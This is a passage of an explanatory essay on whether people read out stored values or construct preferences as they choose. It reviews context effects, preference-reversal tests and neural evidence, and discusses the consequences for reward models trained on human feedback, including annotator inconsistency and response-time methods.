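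### Dividing stored values by the set

A defender of readout can also accept that the menu matters. On this account people have a stored value for each option, but the brain rescales the values according to what else is on offer. The best-known version is divisive normalization, which Summerfield and Dumbalska, in *How does value distract?*, summarize. The brain's response to option A is proportional to

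v(A) / (v(A) + v(B) + v(C))

Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 8 and C is worth 2, and each option's signal is its value divided by the total. The signals for A and B are then 0.50 and 0.40. If C is worth 7 instead, they fall to 0.40 and 0.32, and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. If each signal also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that A's signal is higher than B's falls from 76% to 71%. The noise has to enter after the division, because otherwise the division would shrink the noise along with the gap and the chance would stay the same.

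Dividing every value by the same number can make a preference less clear but cannot reverse it. The equally good fresh burger and salad stay equal whatever the canteen adds to the menu, so this version does not explain the attraction effect. In *Pairwise Normalization*, Landry and Webb (2017) apply the division to one pair of options and one attribute at a time. For example, when the fresh burger is compared with the salad, its taste score becomes 8/(8 + 2). With only these two on the menu, each option's scores total 1. Adding the cold burger raises the fresh burger's total to 2.20 and the salad's to 2.11. Landry and Webb show that their model also produces the compromise effect and some circular preferences.

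Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found evidence of rescaling in monkeys, whose parietal neurons encode the value of an option relative to the other available options. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had found that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded to a juice in the same way whatever other juice was on offer. The two findings are compatible if the orbitofrontal cortex holds stable values and the parietal cortex holds rescaled ones. *Dynamic divisive normalization predicts time-varying value coding in decision-related circuits* (Louie, LoFaro and colleagues, 2014) models rescaling as a process that unfolds during the decision, so it may not be complete before deliberation begins.

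The evidence from human choices is weaker. In 2013 Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher reported that people and monkeys chose less accurately between two good options as the value of a third, worse option rose. Sebastian Gluth and colleagues then repeated the human experiment with more than 100 people and did not find the effect. Summerfield and Dumbalska call the failed replication convincing, because the team preregistered the study, used the original code with the help of the original researchers, and also found no effect in a similar data set from another laboratory.

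In the new data, people did respond more slowly when the third option was more valuable. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the third option early on whatever its value, but lost interest faster if its value was low. Gluth and colleagues explained this with a sequential sampling model in which valuable items attract gaze and looking at an item strengthens the evidence for it. Summerfield and Dumbalska note that this does not account for the monkeys, which responded about ten times faster than the people and were even more prone to the effect. In a reply, *Divisive normalization does influence decisions with multiple alternatives*, Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2020) maintained that normalization does affect human choices.

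Later work suggests that a more valuable third option can help or hurt the choice between the other two. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reports both effects in data from three sites. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* reports that each effect dominates for different combinations of values. This could be true, but a theory that allows both effects is hard to refute unless it specifies in advance where each should appear.

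Context effects can also occur when the brain's code for value does not depend on context. *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value* analyzes neural recordings in which the worst option interfered most with the choice when it was furthest in value from the best ones, the opposite of what normalization predicts. The researchers attribute this to neurons encoding value along a curve instead of a straight line. The curve looked similar while the animal saw only the first offer. Here the other options seem to affect how the brain compares values without changing how it represents each one.

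The other options can also change the values people store. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, people learned the values of options that appeared beside either a poor or a fairly good third option. They later gave lower estimates for the options they had learned beside the better one (effects of 0.66 and 0.42 standard deviations). Someone who learned the value of a burger while eating at an excellent canteen may read out a low value for years, without constructing it when they choose.

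### How robust the attraction effect is

Only the attraction effect clearly violates regularity, so it matters a lot whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that it mostly occurs when researchers describe each option with numbers, such as a durability score of 7.2 for a toaster oven. They ran 19 comparisons with more realistic options, including fruit, jelly beans, hotel rooms and drinks. The target's share rose in three, by at most five points, and fell in 14.

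Most of the falls were small and consistent with regularity, because a few people choose the decoy. The largest reliable fall came from adding a decoy called Duck Fart Spring Water, which cut the share choosing Volvic Spring Water from 70% to 52%. Only 2% chose the decoy, so the competing brand's share must have risen from 30% to 46%. Frederick and colleagues call this a repulsion effect, and it violates regularity just as an attraction effect does.

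They also tested the role of numbers by having people choose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, sometimes with a decoy, a 23% chance of $507. When people read the chances as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When they saw the chances as the shaded part of a wheel, the decoy raised it only from 24% to 26%. Even without the decoy, people chose the $516 gamble more often with the wheel than with numbers (24% against 14%). The preference therefore depended on how the researchers presented the odds, which proponents of the readout view also have to explain.

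Numbers cannot be essential to the attraction effect in general. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, point out that animals show it too, and the animals were not given numerals. Hasan and colleagues list honeybees, hummingbirds, frogs, cats and slime molds among the species in which researchers have reported it.

Hasan, Trueblood and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a registered report, a study whose design a journal accepts before the researchers collect the data. People chose between apartments, and the researchers varied the order of the options, the layout, and whether the information appeared as numbers or graphs. The attraction effect was robust overall. Its size depended on the order and on whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not on the layout, which earlier experiments had suggested mattered a lot.

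Rath and colleagues suggest that many failures have another cause: the decoy was in effect worse than both other options, not just the target. Suppose people have to pick the largest of three rectangles measuring 10 by 5 (the target), 5 by 10 (the competitor) and 10 by 4 (the decoy). The decoy is as wide as the target but less tall. Anyone who compares areas, however, sees that it is also smaller than the competitor, so the target has no special advantage. Rath and colleagues designed star shapes for which people recognized the decoy as worse than the target more clearly than they recognized it as worse than the competitor. In a triangular arrangement, the stars produced an attraction effect, while rectangles produced no overall effect.

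This could also explain some of Frederick and colleagues' results, since a moldy orange is worse than both an apple and a fresh orange. But it doesn't explain their results with gambles. Without the decoy, 86% of people who saw numbers preferred the safe gamble to the $516 one. At least as many should prefer the safe gamble to the decoy, the worse $507 gamble, so the decoy was clearly inferior to both options. It still doubled the $516 gamble's share. Rath and colleagues also cite an experiment with films that met every previously proposed condition for the effect and still found none.

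The attraction effect is real, but it probably depends on people being able to compare options attribute by attribute. Snacks such as crisps and pretzels come without attribute scores, so the snack choices in most accumulation experiments may not depend on the other options as strongly as choices between apartments described by two ratings.

### Choices and prices

The preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic reported usually involve a safer bet with a high chance of a moderate prize, such as a 90% chance of $10, and a riskier bet with a low chance of a large one, such as a 20% chance of $50. Choosing the safer bet but pricing the riskier one higher is more common than the opposite pattern. One explanation is that naming a price in dollars makes people give more weight to the dollar prizes. If so, the way the question is asked changes the value people assign to a bet.

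A smaller change to the question can have a similar effect. People tend to choose a sure $3 over an 80% chance of $4 more often when the choice appears alone than when it is one row in a list of similar choices.

When two procedures for measuring preferences give different results, researchers have usually concluded either that there are no stable preferences to measure or that one of the procedures is biased. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers should first consider a third explanation, which is that preferences are stable and both procedures are unbiased, but one is noisier than the other.

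Suppose 60% of people prefer the safe bet and 40% prefer the risky one, and prices are noisier than choices.

| | Share of people | Choose the safe bet | Price the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the safe bet | 60% | 90% of the time | 60% of the time |
| Prefer the risky bet | 40% | 10% of the time | 40% of the time |
| Everyone | 100% | 58% | 52% |

The group seems more cautious when choosing than when pricing, but each person favors the same bet in both tasks, only less reliably when naming prices.

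O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that choices are the noisier measure, with about twice the standard deviation of valuations. The usual pattern can still appear if most people prefer the risky bet. Suppose 60% do, and people make the choice that fits their preference 60% of the time but name the price that fits it 90% of the time. Then 48% choose the safe bet and 42% price it higher. In about 70% of the observations that O'Donoghue and colleagues analyze from two recent studies, someone with the average valuation would prefer the riskier option on the terms offered. Noisier choices would therefore make people look more cautious when choosing than when valuing in most of these cases.

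### Testing for stable preferences when answers are noisy

In the model of O'Donoghue and colleagues, each person values a given bet exactly as much as one sure amount of money. When she chooses or names a price, she acts on this amount plus an error that averages zero. If the errors can have any shape, every combination of choices and prices is compatible with stable preferences. The researchers therefore assume that errors are symmetric, meaning equally likely in either direction. Each person's answers must then favor the option she truly prefers at least half the time in both tasks.

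This rule still restricts a group only weakly. Suppose half the people always choose the safe bet but price it higher only half the time, while the rest choose it half the time and never price it higher. Overall, the group chooses the safe bet 75% of the time and prices it higher 25% of the time, though nobody has broken the rule. If preferences are also spread symmetrically around their average and errors are unrelated to preferences, the group must favor the same option in both tasks. It could then choose the safe bet 58% of the time and price it higher 52% of the time, but not 58% and 42%.

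O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. In 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the recent ones, more people chose the safe option than valued it more highly, in line with the conventional view. But even under the stricter assumptions, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones differed significantly from what is possible with stable preferences.

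Consistency here is weak evidence for stability, because the test rarely has the power to reject stability. With about 100 people in each task, as in a typical earlier experiment, the test rejects stability only if the shares in the two tasks fall on opposite sides of 50% and each is at least about eight points away from it. Even a change from 90% to 60% would pass the test.

A more demanding test compares the same person's answers in both tasks. Suppose the average person values a bet at $20, but one woman prices it at $15. Part of the difference is probably error, so her true value is probably between $15 and $20. If an experimenter later offers her a choice between the bet and a sure $15, she should usually take the bet. In 1,748 cases of this general kind, people chose the safe option 55% of the time, but stable preferences and the test's other assumptions imply that they would choose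 it less than half the time.

For the strictest test, O'Donoghue and colleagues also assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions. They divided the recent data into 84 groupings, each pairing one valuation task with several choices, and compared the average preference in choices with that in valuations. They rejected stable preferences in 77% of the groupings with one method and 82% with another. The differences were often large. In a case where stable preferences imply a 50% chance of choosing the safe option, the middle half of the first method's estimates ran from 40% to 68%.

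The differences had no consistent direction. Choices implied more caution than valuations in 54% of the groupings with one method and 48% with the other. Choices tended to be more cautious than valuations when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome bet, but less cautious when the bet had three outcomes. Comparisons between two bets showed no clear tendency. If these results hold up, an account in which prices only draw attention to the prizes is too simple.

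Each of these is a joint test of stable preferences and assumptions about noise, so data may fail it because preferences changed or because the errors don't have the assumed shape. The second possibility is a real concern for the strictest test. It assumes a normal distribution, which is symmetric, but the valuations were not (the median was $2.77 above the mean). Weakening the assumptions does not solve the problem, because almost any data would then pass, including data from people whose preferences changed.

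Even if the test rejected stability because of a real difference between the two tasks, that would not show that people construct values. The model assumes that errors average zero, so a procedure that pushes everyone's answers in one direction would also lead to a rejection. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite two other papers from 2026 that explain inconsistencies this way, by combining stable preferences with distortions that depend on what each procedure requires of people. The woman's choices and prices would be the same whether she has one value for the bet and asking for a price distorts her reading of it, as a defender of readout would say, or she worked out a different value for each question, as a defender of construction would say.

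## What the answer means for systems that learn preferences from human choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models, annotators face much the same task as the people in the snack experiments. An annotator sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Engineers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to many thousands of these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If annotators work out their preferences as they choose, the scores may not describe anything they wanted before or afterwards.

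### One score for each answer

Most reward models use a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the probability that an annotator prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, not the noise in the accumulation models. This is the choice rule of the drift-diffusion model. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that the diffusion model reduces exactly to Bradley-Terry when one ignores response times. An answer's score is its value multiplied by a number that depends on the annotator's sensitivity, thresholds and noise. With the settings used earlier, that number is 1, and a one-point gap in value gives a 73% chance that the annotator chooses the higher-valued answer.

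If the annotator becomes more cautious and doubles her thresholds, she picks the better answer 88% of the time and the learned gap doubles to two points, even though she doesn't prefer that answer any more strongly. Choices alone can't show whether an annotator has a strong preference or is just being cautious.

Standard practice assumes, like the readout view, that each answer has one fixed value, but it assumes nothing about the mental process behind the annotator's choices. Ana, who has stored values, and Ben, who constructs his from two attributes, would produce the same reward model, so fixed-stock construction is harmless here.

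### When the average shifts

Suppose Eva compares a short answer with a detailed one. On 70% of days she is in a hurry, and the short answer is worth 1 point more to her. On the other 30% she needs the detail, and the detailed answer is worth 3 points more. She picks the short answer 73% of the time on hurried days and 5% of the time on other days, which comes to 53% overall. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to her choices scores the short answer 0.10 points higher.

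That number doesn't match Eva's preference on any day, or her average preference. On average, the detailed answer is worth more to her, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The model gets the direction wrong because it counts a choice that matters a lot to her the same as one that hardly matters.

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in groups. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) discusses annotators with different tastes whose choices are pooled anonymously. The arithmetic is the same if 70% of annotators always prefer the short answer by 1 point and the rest always prefer the detailed one by 3. Identifying the annotators would solve the problem for the group but not for Eva.

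### When the order of questions matters

If choosing an item makes people value it more, what a reward model learns from their choices depends on the order of the questions. The Reval algorithm raises the value of a chosen snack by $0.18 on average and lowers the value of the rejected one by the same amount, which gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose a woman values crisps and pretzels at $1.50 each. If she is asked to choose between them at the start, she picks the crisps half the time. But if she first picks the crisps three times over snacks she dislikes and turns down the pretzels three times for her favorites, she then values the crisps at $2.04 and the pretzels at $0.96, and picks the crisps 75% of the time.

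This extrapolates from one kind of snack experiment, and the $0.18 may reflect values that drifted on their own. Annotators also usually judge a given text only once. The risk is greater for systems that choose each new question based on earlier answers, because they may stop asking about an option that lost early and so never correct its ranking if it was too low.

### When no set of scores fits

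If people's preference between two answers depends on which other answers are available, as in the attraction effect, no fixed score for each answer can represent their preferences. Most annotators see only two answers at a time, but the same problem can arise when they compare pairs.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the exact condition for scores to reproduce all the choices, which is that the log odds of the choices add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The log odds of a choice are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of picking one answer and the probability of picking the other.

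Suppose annotators compare three answers to a medical question, each pair 100 times. A is the best, B is correct but incomplete, and C is fluent but contains a serious error. B's first line contradicts the error, so annotators who compare B with C notice it. A makes the same correction in its last paragraph, and many annotators miss it.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
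| A | | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| B | 45 | | 73 | 118 |
| C | 45 | 27 | | 72 |

A Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C 77% of the time. If A actually beats C only 55% of the time, the scores can't match all three rates. When every pair is compared equally often, the model ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first even though A wins most of its comparisons with each rival. Xing constructs a similar case in which the majority picks the better answer in every pair but the fitted ranking is wrong.

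The same paper examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. The votes contain a circular component that is too large to be sampling noise and that no single score per model can represent.

Xing attributes such circles to limited attention rather than constructed values. In this account, each answer has a "deliberative reward", the evaluation a person would reach after considering everything relevant, and how clearly people see it depends on the pair of answers they are comparing. This is a readout model with uneven access. It suits the medical question, where there is a fact about which answer is better. It is less clear that someone choosing between two poems would reach the same verdict no matter how she deliberated.

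Cyclic choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) and evenly split votes are both bad for a reward model, whether deliberation constructs preferences or reads out stored values. When votes split evenly, the two answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. Xing proves that choices alone are not enough to distinguish these two possibilities.

### How consistent annotators are

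In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should check whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They looked for inconsistency in two data sets, PRISM, where people scored language models' answers, and PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. They used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

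| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The median annotator in PRISM was far less consistent than the data set as a whole, so a minority of people with many consistent pairs must have lowered the overall rate of inconsistency.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, a person had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and that person's ratings differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

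| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (the person has no real opinion) | 25 | A routine greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

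The 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that content strongly predicted which of the four types a case fell into, since every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude. But they define a non-attitude partly by content that gives no basis for a preference, so this result was close to guaranteed. Someone who reads out a stored value with a lot of noise could also rate the same answer 87 and 54.

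The figure of 35.7% for PluriHarms overstates the problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful. The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged the prompts equivalent. For these, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Because the wording differed even in these three pairs, some annotators may have seen a real difference in harm.

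The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

This finding has the clearest practical consequence, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts. And part of the link between severity and consistency may come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, the filter would favor severe annotators over careful ones.

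Ghafouri and colleagues argue that screening out careless people isn't enough, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and demographic and psychological traits explained little of it. They agree that when an annotator prefers one answer in 75% of contexts, it is often reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. But they argue that the same 75% could come from someone with no opinion who follows the order on the screen, and that even a better noise model won't distinguish the two on its own.

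A third reply is that the errors average out in large data sets. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that averaging may not remove systematic errors. Another reply is that the problem may be rare in other data sets or do little harm to the finished language model. They accept that both questions are open. PRISM and PluriHarms let them find similar items that the same person had rated, which most RLHF data sets don't.

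### Adding response times

If choices contain too little information about the strength of a preference, response times are an obvious place to look for more. Dividing the two drift-diffusion formulas by each other, with the noise set to 1, gives

v = B(2P − 1) / (mean decision time)

where P is the probability of choosing the first option. A person who chooses consistently and quickly has a strong preference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. The skips reveal little about which products they dislike most, but the speed of the skips does.

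The gain depends on how strong the preference is. The last column below shows how many choices without times give as much information about the gap as one choice with its time, calculated for the earlier settings using the variance formulas of Sawarni and colleagues.

| Value gap | Chooses the better option | Mean decision time | One timed choice is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 s | 1.2 choices |
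| 3 | 95% | 0.60 s | 3.3 choices |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 s | 34 choices |

For a close call, timing adds almost nothing. For a very strong preference, it is worth dozens of extra questions.

Using this in practice is harder, because engineers rarely ask the same question often enough to know its mean decision time. They have to estimate that time, t, from similar questions, and any error in t spoils the score. Sawarni and colleagues designed a training method that largely removes this weakness. Write Y for the choice (+1 or −1), T for the time it took, r for the score gap to be learned and r₀ for a rough first estimate of the gap from choices alone. With thresholds at 1, their method makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average and after squaring:

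Y − T·r₀ − t·(r − r₀)

The estimated time t now multiplies only the difference between the final score gap and the first estimate, so a mistake in t hardly matters if the first estimate is roughly right. The method beat choice-only training in every reported experiment, including one with about 500,000 images. But all the response times came from a simulated diffusion process, so the experiments show only that the method works if people behave exactly like the model.

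*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that an annotator's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than the same annotator's slower ones. The method ranks each person's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. With simulated response times, it matched the performance of a Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data.

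Kaufmann and colleagues also tried using response times on MultiPref, a data set of real annotators comparing texts, but the times did not help. The researchers suggest that the annotators' extra tasks, such as justifying their choices, obscured the link between time and preference. Reading time is another likely problem, since long answers take longer to judge even when one is clearly better. Agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair helped more, raising accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

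### Why timing depends more on fixed values

On hurried days, Eva's preference is weak and she takes 0.92 seconds on average to choose. On other days, it is strong and she takes 0.60. Applied to all her choices together, the formula for v puts the short answer ahead by 0.13 points. This estimate is slightly worse than the 0.10 from choices alone, and both have the wrong sign. The formula averages her preference over the seconds she spends deliberating, so the hurried days, when her preference is weaker, count more. Sawarni and colleagues assume that everybody shares one reward function and that the data already record any differences between people. This example violates that assumption.

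Echenique and colleagues avoid the error by weighting each choice based on how long it took. With thresholds at 1, their formula gives a weight of about 4 to a choice made in 0.2 seconds, 1 at half a second, 0.16 at one second and almost 0 at two seconds. They prove that these weights give the correct average for any mixture of preferences. With enough choices, the method would give an estimate that Eva values the detailed answer 0.2 points more on average.

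The proof concerns different annotators, but it applies equally to one person whose values change from day to day. It does not cover values that change during deliberation, which several construction theories propose. It also requires everyone to have the same thresholds. The weights make the estimate depend heavily on the fastest choices, so a click made without reading would look like an extremely strong preference and count about 25 times as much as a choice that took a second.

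On real data, using response times improved the estimates only slightly. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between money now and more money later. They measured how closely each method recovered the participants' average preference, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Using response times raised the score from about 0.994 to 0.998.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, found a larger gain. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices. In a food experiment with 42 participants, they tested it on people unlike those it had trained on. It predicted 63.1% of their choices correctly from 16 example choices, and 70.5% when it also had their response times. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a person's preferences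 can shift over time, but their model assigns fixed preferences to each type of person.

All of these methods use response times to measure the gap between two values. That is riskier than using choices, because deliberation can be slow for reasons unrelated to the gap. The theorem of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues requires weaker assumptions about response times, but it often supports no conclusion.

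### Choices against written instructions

People could instead tell a system what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two approaches in an experiment with 267 people. Each participant made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices. The researchers checked how many of the new choices the language model Claude Opus 4.5 could predict.

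| What the model received | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The written instructions | 71% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if the choices came from the harder questions or from questions designed to reveal common departures from standard economic theory. Easy questions helped less, presumably because nearly everyone answers them the same way. When the model wrote the description of a person's preferences from her 13 choices, it correctly predicted 73% of her new choices, so the difficulty seems to lie in putting preferences into words.

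Two earlier choices predict later ones as well as a considered statement does. This would not happen if people made up their preferences from nothing each time, so it is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the construction view. It also weakens the case for asking people directly as a way to avoid the problems of choice data.

The result doesn't establish that people have fixed values. The session took 27 minutes on average, so anyone in a hurry would have been in a hurry throughout. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, and giving the model all 13 of a person's choices raised its accuracy by only nine points over predictions made with no information about that person. People who departed more often from standard theory were also harder to predict. Each additional departure lowered accuracy by 4.1 points when the model used their instructions and by 2.6 points when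 it used their choices.

Participants were poor judges of which approach suited them. When they chose an agent to act for them and one agent was better, 56% picked the better one, which was not significantly more than chance.

### Learners that model deliberation

A system could also try to learn how a person arrives at her choices. Xing takes a step in this direction with a model in which the log odds of a choice are

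η + β · (difference in deliberative reward)

Here β is how much attention the annotator gives to the difference, and η is any bias unrelated to it, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left. Many combinations of β, η and the difference fit the same choices, so a learner needs other evidence to separate them, such as response times or eye movements. Even when the learner knows about the inattention, if annotators give half as much attention, it takes about four times as many choices to find out which answer is better.

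If a person's values shift, the learner would need to infer their current state. Suppose it has learned that Eva has two kinds of day. If she has just picked the short answer, there is a 97% chance that she is in a hurry, and she will pick the short answer again 71% of the time. If she has just picked the detailed one, she will pick the short answer next 32% of the time. A reward model with one fixed score predicts 53% in both cases. Sun and colleagues designed their method for differences between people, but it could do something similar if its example choices came from the same day.

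Glazier and colleagues built decision field theory into an artificial agent so that it weighs competing goals roughly as a person would. This may make the agent's compromises more human-like, but it doesn't reveal what a particular person wants.

### Checks on feedback data

Engineers can find out how far their annotators depart from fixed values by asking them a few questions more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions, rewording them and randomizing their order.

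Repeats are most informative when they are spaced at more than one interval. If Eva sees the same pair twice on one day, her choices match 70% of the time, but if she sees it on two different days, they match only 50% of the time. Someone with fixed values who picks the short answer 53% of the time would match herself about 50% of the time in both cases. With about a hundred same-day repeats and a hundred different-day repeats, an engineer could usually tell Eva from this person. Same-day repeats should be far enough apart that people don't remember their answer, because remembering it would make them look more consistent than they are.

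Engineers need to check for two kinds of order effect. Swapping the left and right answers shows whether annotators favor one side. Giving different annotators the same questions in different sequences shows whether earlier choices affect later ones. To test whether wording changes the choices, engineers can ask some people which answer is better and others which is worse, or ask for ratings as well as choices. To test whether one score per answer can explain the choices, they can have people compare answers A, B and C in all three pairs and check whether the log odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero.

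Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that the scores mean what the engineer thinks. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could be consistent while judging different things, and the engineer would have to interview them or compare their answers across many items to find out.

The checks cost money because each repeated question takes the place of a new one. Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeats would be useful, but they do not say how small. They also have not shown that filtering or reweighting annotators based on these checks produces a better reward model.
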